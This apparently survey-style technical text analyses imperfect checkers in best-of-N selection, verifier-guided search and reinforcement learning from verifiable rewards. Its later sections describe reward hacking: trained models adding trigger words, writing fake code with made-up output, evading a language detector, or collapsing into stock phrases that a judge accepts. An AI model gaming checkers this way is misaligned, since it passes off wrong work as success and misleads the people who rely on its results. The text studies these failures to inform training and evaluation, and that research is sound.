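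With ten answers, the calculation has four steps:

- All ten fail with probability 0.77¹⁰ = 0.073, so at least one passes with probability 0.927.
- If any pass, the chosen answer is correct with probability 95 ÷ 230 = 0.413.
- If none pass, the system picks a failing answer, which is correct with probability 5 ÷ 770 = 0.006.
- The total is 0.927 × 0.413 + 0.073 × 0.006 = 0.383.

| Answers sampled | At least one passes | Chosen answer is correct | At least one is correct |
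|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 73% | 30% | 41% |
| 10 | 93% | 38% | 65% |
| 20 | 99% | 41% | 88% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 41% | over 99.9% |

The last column is pass@N, which a perfect selector would achieve. More sampling makes it more likely that some answer passes, but 59% of passing answers are still wrong, so accuracy never exceeds about 41%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula for a system that submits nothing when every answer fails:

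accuracy = share of passes that are correct × (1 − (1 − pass probability)^N)

The proof assumes that the answers to a problem are independent of one another, which near-duplicates would violate.

The ceiling is much higher on easier problems. With the same checker, it is 86% when half of the answers are correct and 98% when nine in ten are. Even on the hard problem, selection is four times as accurate as a single attempt.

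### Early evidence from code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument for systems that resample programs until one passes the unit tests. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the checker and the longer EvalPlus suites as the standard of correctness. With unlimited sampling, a model's accuracy on a task approaches the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model does better than that in a single attempt, the weaker one can't catch up by sampling more. Some of the weaker models they tested could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

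The exact ceilings depend on the longer test suites being right. Zhang's audit found that fewer than half of the MBPP programs that failed only the stronger tests were incorrect, so the true ceilings on MBPP may be higher. The analysis also assumes that the original tests never reject a correct program.

In this study, a larger share of the weaker models' passing answers were wrong. Iyengar found that the false positive rate on HumanEval rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures a different quantity, the share of wrong answers that pass. GPT-4 and CodeGen-16B differed in the same way in Liu and colleagues' data. A ceiling calculated from one policy's error rates therefore doesn't apply to another policy.

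### Three value models with the same calibration

The 41% ceiling applies to a value model that reproduces every verdict. Other value models can be just as well calibrated to the verdicts and do much better or much worse. Here are three for the same hard problem:

- The verdict predictor scores every passing answer at 1 and every failing answer at 0.
- The correctness recogniser can tell correct programs from wrong ones, but the checker's mistakes are random and it can't predict them. It scores correct programs at 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.15.
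- The bug recogniser works with a checker that accepts every program with one particular bug and no other wrong program. It scores programs with the bug at 1.00, correct ones at 0.95 and the rest at 0.

All three have an expected calibration error of zero against the verdicts. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a correct answer with each.

| Answers sampled | Verdict predictor | Correctness recogniser | Bug recogniser |
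|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 30% | 41% | 22% |
| 10 | 38% | 65% | 17% |
| 20 | 41% | 88% | 5% |
| No limit | 41% | 100% | 0% |

The bug recogniser helps at first because it rules out most wrong programs. But 13.5% of all programs have the bug, and each of these scores higher than every correct program. The chance that none of 20 programs has the bug is only 5.5%.

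*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the shares of correct and wrong answers that score above each possible cutoff. If answers to a single problem are either right or wrong and are sampled independently from a fixed policy, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the policy's single-attempt accuracy, π, and the ROC curve.

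With two answers, the whole curve matters, through the area under it (the AUROC):

accuracy of best-of-2 = π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC

The three value models have AUROCs of 0.90, 1.00 and 0.85, which give 17.2%, 19.0% and 16.3%. As the number of answers grows, only the very highest scores matter. If a correct answer is r times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score, accuracy approaches

rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

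For the verdict predictor, r is 0.95 ÷ 0.15 = 6.3, which gives the 41% ceiling. Reaching 90% on this problem would take an r of 81.

Dorner and colleagues prove that one generally can't predict results with many samples from results with a few, as the three models illustrate. They also show that accuracy can fall with more sampling only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones. On GSM8K, Qwen3 judges with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters selected answers equally well from a small number of samples, but their performance diverged as the number grew. The judges were language models prompted to score answers from 0 to 10, so the experiment doesn't show how often trained value models behave this way.

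### The optimiser's curse

A selected answer can be worse than its score suggests even when every label is right. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example, in which three options are each worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

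Suppose a search compares ten half-written answers, each with a 0.50 chance of success. It estimates each chance from eight completions marked by a perfect checker. On average, the highest of the ten estimates is 0.76. With 800 completions per answer, it would be about 0.53, because larger samples reduce the random error. But with the running example's checker, an answer with a 0.10 chance of being correct would still have a 0.23 chance of passing, however many completions the search used.

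*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that repeatedly adopt their best-measured change, gives a formula for the overstatement when measurements are fresh and errors are normally distributed:

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × spread × average maximum

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between the options. Spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, and the average maximum is the expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 when N is 10. In the half-written example, the reliability is 0 and the spread is 0.18, so the formula gives 0.27, close to the exact 0.26. The overstatement is largest when there are no real differences between the options. Choosing among such options does no harm, but a system that treats the winning score of 0.76 as a probability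 will be badly overconfident.

### Calibrated overall, overconfident among the winners

A calibrated value model can still have this problem, because calibration is an average over all answers and best-of-N doesn't select evenly from them. Suppose the policy writes ten answers to each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and the labels are perfect. On each easy problem, all ten answers score 0.90. On each hard problem, one answer scores 0.90 and the other nine score 0.10.

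| Problems | Answers scoring 0.90 | Correct | Selected by best-of-10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 950 | 100 | 95 |
| Hard | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 1,100 | 990 (90%) | 200 | 135 (67.5%) |

The value model is calibrated at 0.90, and also at 0.10 if a tenth of the answers with that score are correct. But only 67.5% of the selected answers are correct, even though they all scored 0.90. Hard problems account for 9% of all answers that scored 0.90 but half of the selected ones. An audit of a system that uses best-of-10 should therefore examine the selected answers as well as a random sample of all answers.

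The 2026 paper *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, on choosing treatments from past data, constructs a more extreme case by fitting a straight line to data that are sparse at one end. The model is accurate and calibrated on the data as a whole, but the treatment with the highest predicted benefit lies at the sparse end, where the real benefit is zero. Checking the model's fit on held-out data doesn't prevent this, because choosing the best treatment changes which cases matter. A search over thousands of answers can similarly find answers of a kind that was rare in the value model's training data.

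### How many answers to sample

As shown earlier, a system that sets its budget from the pass probability generates too few answers to hard problems. For a 99% chance of at least one success on the hard problem, the same formula gives 18 answers with the pass probability of 0.23, but 44 with the correctness probability of 0.10. The chance that 18 answers include a correct one is only 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

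Raising the budget from 18 to 44 answers would fix that shortfall, but if the verdict predictor makes the final choice, accuracy rises only from 40.9% to 41.3%. Park and colleagues state that the formula in their adaptive sampling method guarantees the target accuracy only if the scorer perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The extra 26 answers are worth generating only if something better than the checker, such as an expert or a stronger test suite, will make the final choice.

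Using one average success rate for many problems causes a separate error. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 MATH problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

### Searching through unfinished answers

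In each round, beam search extends several partial answers, keeps those the value model scores highest and discards the rest, so one mistake can remove an attempt that would have succeeded. If only one attempt is promising and each round has a 5% chance of discarding it, it survives ten rounds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, a theoretical paper, finds that apparently harmless errors can build up during generation and make standard search methods fail badly.

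Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested search with two 7-billion-parameter policies on GSM8K and MATH. Search guided by value models or process reward models did better than repeated sampling with few samples. Its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually it did worse than repeated sampling.

Wang and colleagues had better results with a larger dataset and a different final step. Their search chooses among finished answers by weighted majority vote, which they found worked much better than returning the answer with the highest score. One overrated solution has little influence on a vote unless others reach the same result. The value model also helped without search. Weighting the votes of 256 independent answers by its scores produced more than half of the full method's 6-point gain over plain majority voting.

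The gains were less consistent with a stronger policy. With a 14-billion-parameter model, value-guided search was 1.4 points ahead of plain majority voting on average but 7.4 points behind on the 2025 AIME. This may be partly because the value model had learned from completions by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Voting works only when a program can group the answers, which is harder for code than for numbers, and it favours a wrong answer if the policy reaches that answer often.

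### When to select, stop or abstain

Selection helps when high-scoring answers to a problem are more likely to be correct than the others, even if the scores are inaccurate probabilities. Many scorers meet this standard. *UniScale* (2026), a study of choosing between models and sampling strategies, measured an AUROC of 0.81 against correctness on 105,840 answers to 210 questions. If that figure held within a problem that the policy solves half the time, best-of-2 would raise accuracy from 50% to about 65%. But AUROC can be lower within problems than across them. For a model that judges patches on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found 0.79 across tasks and 0.75 within them.

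Iyengar also compared selectors on public collections of answers, mostly from older models such as Llama 3. A combined score from many judges and reward models chose a correct answer on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. This advantage did not carry over to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the combined score chose a correct answer on about 43% of questions, while a single judge's verdict on each answer did so on 46–49%.

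Using more judges has similarly mixed effects. At least six of eight judges marked the answer correct for a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, so taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one made almost no difference. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the majority vote added 4.8 points with 64 answers per question.

Rejecting low-scoring answers can be worse than no selection when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent solved 32.5% of tasks with one attempt. The rate fell to 25.1% when the system submitted a patch only if the judging model scored it at least 0.5, because some correct patches scored too low and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar used a small set of tasks with known outcomes to choose the cutoff for each number of attempts. The best policy was no cutoff for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two, and a stricter one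 for four or more. Submitting the highest-scoring patch without any cutoff did at least as well for every number of attempts.

If the selector can't tell one pass from another, sampling more answers after the first pass is wasted. In the running example, a system that stops at the first pass generates 1 ÷ 0.23 = 4.3 answers on average and is right 41% of the time, while best-of-5 is right 30% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that stopping at the first answer that scores above a suitable cutoff is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, provided the ROC curve is concave. However, the number of samples varies, and generating them in parallel is harder. In simulations on programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first pass and using the saved samples on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about half a percentage point.

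The comparisons so far treat a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and abstaining scores 0. An answer is then worth submitting only if its chance of being correct exceeds c ÷ (1 + c). When c is 1, the threshold is 50%, so the system should abstain on the hard problem even if an answer passes. On the problem with a correctness probability of 0.50, a passing answer is worth submitting unless c exceeds about 6.

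Stroebl and colleagues measured this trade-off on HumanEval with up to 200 attempts per task. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even though sampling itself carried no penalty. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

The best limit on the number of attempts is low because repeated failure is evidence that a task is hard. In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones, so a passing program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After the tests reject one attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two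 rejections it is 97%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second attempt is still worthwhile on average, but a third is not.

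## When do checker errors turn into reward hacking?

Checker errors turn into reward hacking when the policy can learn to write the wrong answers that the checker accepts. Random errors mostly slow training, because correct answers still get more reward on average. But a wrong answer that always passes gets as much reward as a correct one, and training can make it more common.

Unlike the search methods in the previous section, reinforcement learning changes the policy, and with it the mix of answers that reach the checker. On the running example's hardest problem, 10% of answers are correct and 23% pass. If the checker errs at random, a correct answer earns a reward 95% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, so training steadily favours correct answers.

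Suppose every wrong answer that passes has the same bug, which the checker always accepts, and every correct answer that fails uses the same format. Training then removes the answers that the checker rejects. If it makes every passing answer more common by the same factor, the policy ends up as shown in the last column of this table.

| | Before training | After long training, random errors | After long training, persistent errors |
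|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pass | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Answers that are correct | 10% | nearly 100% | 41% |
| Passes that are correct | 41% | nearly 100% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the last column the checker is unchanged, but it accepts every wrong answer that remains. An audit of the original policy would have found a false positive rate of 15%, which does not apply to the trained policy. The 41% is also the ceiling for best-of-N on this problem, because neither training nor selection distinguishes between passing answers.

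### When errors are random

An equation from Rad and colleagues gives the speed at which GRPO removes wrong answers when the checker errs at random. If p is the share of the policy's answers to one problem that are wrong, then in the simplest case

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. GRPO divides its rewards by σ, the standard deviation of the verdicts, so J ÷ σ is the average difference in credit between a correct answer and a wrong one. The remaining factors slow learning when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

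J is the only factor in the equation that can be negative, so its sign decides whether wrong answers become more or less common. They die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is 0, the checker's verdicts carry no information and the policy drifts. The size of J affects the speed of the change. For the running example's checker, the equation gives 57% of the speed of a perfect checker when 90% of answers are wrong, 80% when half are, and 71% when a tenth are. Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors delay the policy but do not change where it ends.

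The derivation assumes that all wrong answers to a problem have the same chance of passing, and all correct answers the same chance of failing. It also assumes very small updates that are averaged over unlimited samples. The policy must already solve the problem occasionally, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

The analysis also leaves out the penalty that many training runs include for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty). With this penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level above zero that depends on J, so random checker errors can permanently keep the model from perfect accuracy, even in theory.

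The equation applies to each problem separately, so a high average J doesn't rule out reward hacking on individual problems. J can be negative on a problem whose answer key contains the policy's usual mistake, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping the unit test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems on the first attempt. The reported figures are averages over five runs for each setting.

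| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind the clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same result.

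### How much random error can training tolerate?

Some experiments find that checker errors do very little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports on an eight-billion-parameter model trained on MBPP, where the reward is the share of three unit tests that a program passes. Each time a problem came up, the researchers decided at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of answers. Late in training, average validation reward was within 1 point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. But the confidence intervals are wide. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite this paper as evidence that training tolerates a 15% error rate, but according to its revised version, the results do not establish a general threshold.

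Reversing the pass/fail results of a whole group of answers is an unusually mild kind of error. It reverses the credit each answer receives, so if it happens 20% of the time, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the update without reversals and has the same direction. Reversing the results of individual answers instead, 10% of the time, lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864. Replacing the tests with a four-billion-parameter judging model, whose errors were not random, lowered it to 0.704.

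In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation makes up for random errors, as it should if the errors only slow training. They trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, varying both error rates from 0 to 50% and sampling 8, 16 or 32 answers per problem. Sampling more answers helped, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained. By the formula they fitted to the larger model's results, error rates of 40% each lowered accuracy by about 18 points, while going from 8 answers to 32 raised it by about 7.

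This is weaker evidence against "rate, not fate" than it looks. The runs used a KL penalty, under which the theory allows a lasting gap. They also covered the data only once, with one run per setting. The fitted formula implies that a checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers trains a better model than a perfect checker does, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues say to treat this result with care. In an additional test, using 64 answers per problem with 30% errors worked better than using 4 answers with none.

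The two studies also disagree about which errors are worse. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm, but in the Python experiment false positives did more harm at the same J. False positives also do more harm under the fitted formula for the smaller Qwen model, so the question seems unsettled. Either way, random errors usually reduce accuracy somewhat when the training budget is fixed.

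### Delay, plateau or collapse

Real checkers repeat their mistakes, which breaks the assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute these sums exactly, so the team could build checkers with chosen faults and track true accuracy throughout training.

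They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Both started with about 20% of their answers correct. Besides random errors, the researchers introduced several persistent ones:

- Some checkers rejected correct answers written with a common formatting mark, or written in English.
- Some accepted a wrong answer if it was close enough to the right one.
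- Some accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

The table gives the share of answers that were correct on 500 new problems after training.

| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
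| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers with a word linked to writing code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and persistent false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models first learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection and then improved as usual. This happened even with the checker that rejected English, although it initially rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified. False negatives that the policy can't avoid are worse, because if a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no useful signal there and cannot improve.

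For the checker that accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50, after which nearly every answer in a group passed. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so training plateaued while many answers were still slightly wrong.

The two keyword checkers had the same kind of fault but very different effects. When the keyword was a polite word, the models kept doing the arithmetic and added the word at the start. When the keyword was linked to code, they wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, and accuracy collapsed.

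A keyword checker never rejects a correct answer, so its J can't fall below 0. If its errors were random, it could at most stop the policy from improving. The collapse was possible because the checker passed every wrong answer that contained the keyword and rejected all other wrong answers.

Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter model. The faults were artificial and the task was simple, so the results show what effect persistent errors can have but not how often errors in real checkers have it.

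### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word was so much more harmful than the other, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average credit that answers containing the trigger would receive from a perfect checker. Suppose half the answers in every group are correct, so a correct answer gets a credit of +1 and a wrong one −1. If 7 of 10 answers containing the trigger are correct, its conditional advantage is (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.4. If only 3 are correct, it is −0.4. A positive value means that the trigger tends to accompany correct answers.

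The researchers then trained OLMo with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the original model's answers. Here are four of the runs.

| Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Rewarding a phrase that was correlated with correct answers led to a plateau whether the phrase was common or rare, because it spread along with the correct answers. Rewarding a phrase that was correlated with wrong answers caused collapse if the phrase was common, but rare phrases tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but final accuracy was 2% with one and 89% with the other.

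A low error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee good results. In one test, the researchers halved the range accepted by the checker that allowed approximate answers, so that it tolerated errors only above the right answer or only below it. The narrower checker accepted fewer wrong answers from the untrained policy, but training against it gave worse results, particularly for OLMo. The researchers suggest that it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

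Whether checker errors lead to reward hacking depends as much on the policy as on the checker. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the code-related word that triggered false passes during training, so it was unharmed by the fault that ruined the other models. The trigger's reliability also matters. When the same word earned a false pass only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, presumably because correct arithmetic soon earned more reward.

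Using a perfect checker every tenth step turned a plateau into something like a delay, but preventing collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Training on weak unit tests

The best evidence on naturally occurring checker errors comes from Zhang, who rewarded one set of models for passing the original MBPP tests and another for passing the much larger extended suite. Training was otherwise the same for both sets, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the same 250 tasks, 400 steps of GRPO and five random seeds. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and scored both sets on 292 other tasks with extended tests.

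The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On the other tasks they were 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points behind to 0.42 ahead. Both sets of models improved on the untrained model, so failed training doesn't explain the small gap. The weak original tests inflated the training reward but didn't noticeably reduce performance on the other tasks.

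Some of the extra reward went to correct programs that the extended tests would have rejected. In the audit described earlier, 47.57% of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests were actually incorrect. The share was 45% and 63% for the two other model families in the study.

These wrong programs could have set off the kind of spiral that Egashira and colleagues produced. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended tests, so only suspect code received positive credit. But programs that failed the extended tests made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth.

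Zhang concludes that the weak tests were selecting mistakes the model already made, not teaching it new ones. Samples from the untrained models support this. On 11 of the main sources of false positives, Zhang kept the sampled programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. On 9 of the 11, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these samples as it was after training. The wrong programs also varied widely. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, whereas a policy that had found a reliable trick would probably have repeated it.

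A longer run might have given the policy time to find such a trick, so Zhang trained the two other families for 800 steps. The share of false positives did not grow there either, though in one family a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected. The models were small by current standards, and a stronger policy might infer more about what the tests leave out. In one family, the models trained on the original tests were also 1.60 points behind on the held-out tasks whose original tests were weakest, which hints at harm, but in another family they were ahead.

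### Why one fault spreads and another does not

The keyword in the arithmetic experiments worked on every problem, so each false pass reinforced something the policy could reuse. The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from task to task. Code that leaves out a rare case might pass one task's tests and fail the next task's, and the policy isn't shown which inputs the tests cover. Whether the same error works across problems probably explains most of the difference between the two results, although no experiment has varied this directly.

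Judging models tend to have faults that a policy can exploit repeatedly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge approved answers that merely announced some reasoning, and eventually 94% of the trained policy's outputs were the same stock phrase. In another, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of judge quality when judges score answers against lists of criteria. When a policy was trained with a weak judge, its reward rose sharply while its scores from a panel of stronger models levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, that policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

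Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for the wrong share of passes to grow. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. For each kind of answer, consider the direction in which changing the network's parameters would raise the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call this direction w for wrong answers that pass, c for correct answers and r for rejected answers. If s is the wrong share of passes, it grows exactly when

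(w − c) · (c − r) + s × |w − c|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it increases with s because wrong answers that are already common contribute more to each update. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour passing wrong answers over correct ones. It can be negative, in which case learning the task properly favours correct answers over passing wrong ones. MBPP may be such a case, if careful programming helps on every task and exploiting a gap in the tests helps on only one.

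In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, the change in accuracy depended on the share of passes that were wrong at the start. At 10% accuracy improved, at 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. By the end, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The setup made this failure likely, because the prompts contained a misleading hint and the model had already been trained on examples of the fault. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training updates, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

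### Noise, hacking and deception

Label noise consists of wrong verdicts from the checker, and a fixed set of answers can have many of them even if nobody trains a policy on those answers. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward through behaviour that does not accomplish the task.

Moya and colleagues use a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if one policy can score higher on it than another while doing worse at the real task. A checker with constant random errors and a positive J does not meet this definition, because a higher pass rate always means more correct answers. A checker that always accepts a particular bug does meet it, because a policy that writes only that bug passes every time and solves nothing. Training does not necessarily find such a policy, and in Zhang's experiment it apparently did not.

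Deliberate deception would also require that the model aims to make someone believe something false. High reward with low accuracy is not evidence of that aim, because training reinforces whatever passes, and a policy can learn a habit that gets wrong answers past a checker without representing the checker at all. The wrong programs in Zhang's audit look like honest attempts. OLMo's trick with the language detector looks more like cheating, but it got correct answers past a checker that was wrongly rejecting them. Hacking can still matter beyond the task. Zhang cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that a model that learns to hack its rewards can later misbehave much more broadly.

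### Refitting the value model as the policy changes

A value model predicts outcomes for one policy, so developers have to refit it as the policy changes. PPO continually refits its critic. But the new labels come from the same checker, so refitting restores calibration only to that checker's verdicts.

In the digit-replacement experiment, a value model fitted to the final policy could output 0.994 for every answer and be perfectly calibrated to the verdicts. Its Brier score would be 0.006 against the verdicts but 0.97 against correctness, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Its expected calibration error against correctness would also be 0.97. On any measure based on verdicts, the value model would appear to have become more accurate during training, mostly because the verdicts had become so easy to predict.

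The arithmetic experiments suggest that the size of this problem varies with the checker. With the checker that accepted approximate answers, nearly everything passed and 69% of Qwen's final answers were correct, so a prediction near 1 would be about 0.3 too high as an estimate of correctness. If nearly everything also passed under the keyword checkers, the value model would make the same prediction for both, although 64% of answers were correct with one and about 1% with the other. Its predictions could not distinguish these cases from each other or from a policy that had mastered the task.

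These are inferences from pass rates and accuracies, since none of the experiments trained a value model. They follow from the earlier result that training targets the pass probability, if the refitting succeeds. Real critics often fit poorly, which would add a different kind of error.

A critic in this position would also do nothing to stop the hacking. It would predict a reward near 1 and the policy would receive a reward near 1, so the difference between them, which drives learning, would be close to zero. A value model trained on an earlier policy might show that something had changed, because its predictions would no longer match the pass rate, but the same mismatch would appear if the policy had got better at the task.

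A calibration curve fitted to an earlier audit also goes out of date when the policy discovers a bug that the checker accepts, because wrong answers then fill the top scores. With faults like those in MBPP, an early audit would probably stay accurate for longer, because by Zhang's figures about 7% of rewarded programs were wrong at both the start and the end of training.

The closest direct test used a learned reward model instead of a critic. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a model built by their company, FuturixAI, to estimate the probability that each answer was correct, and trained a small Qwen policy on those estimates. They calibrated the reward model on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it. Across 25,600 answers the policy generated during training, the reward model's expected calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary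 language model judge built on the same network. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, with no sign of reward hacking. Training on the answer key gave almost exactly the same accuracy.

Calibration was worse where the policy was weak. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the reward model gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward model was frozen, so it learned nothing from faulty verdicts during the run, and the main comparison lasted only 100 steps. The experiment also used math-verify to decide which answers were correct, so any mistakes it made would affect the calibration figures. Testing the inference about critics would require refitting a critic to a checker with known persistent errors and adjudicating samples as the policy changes.
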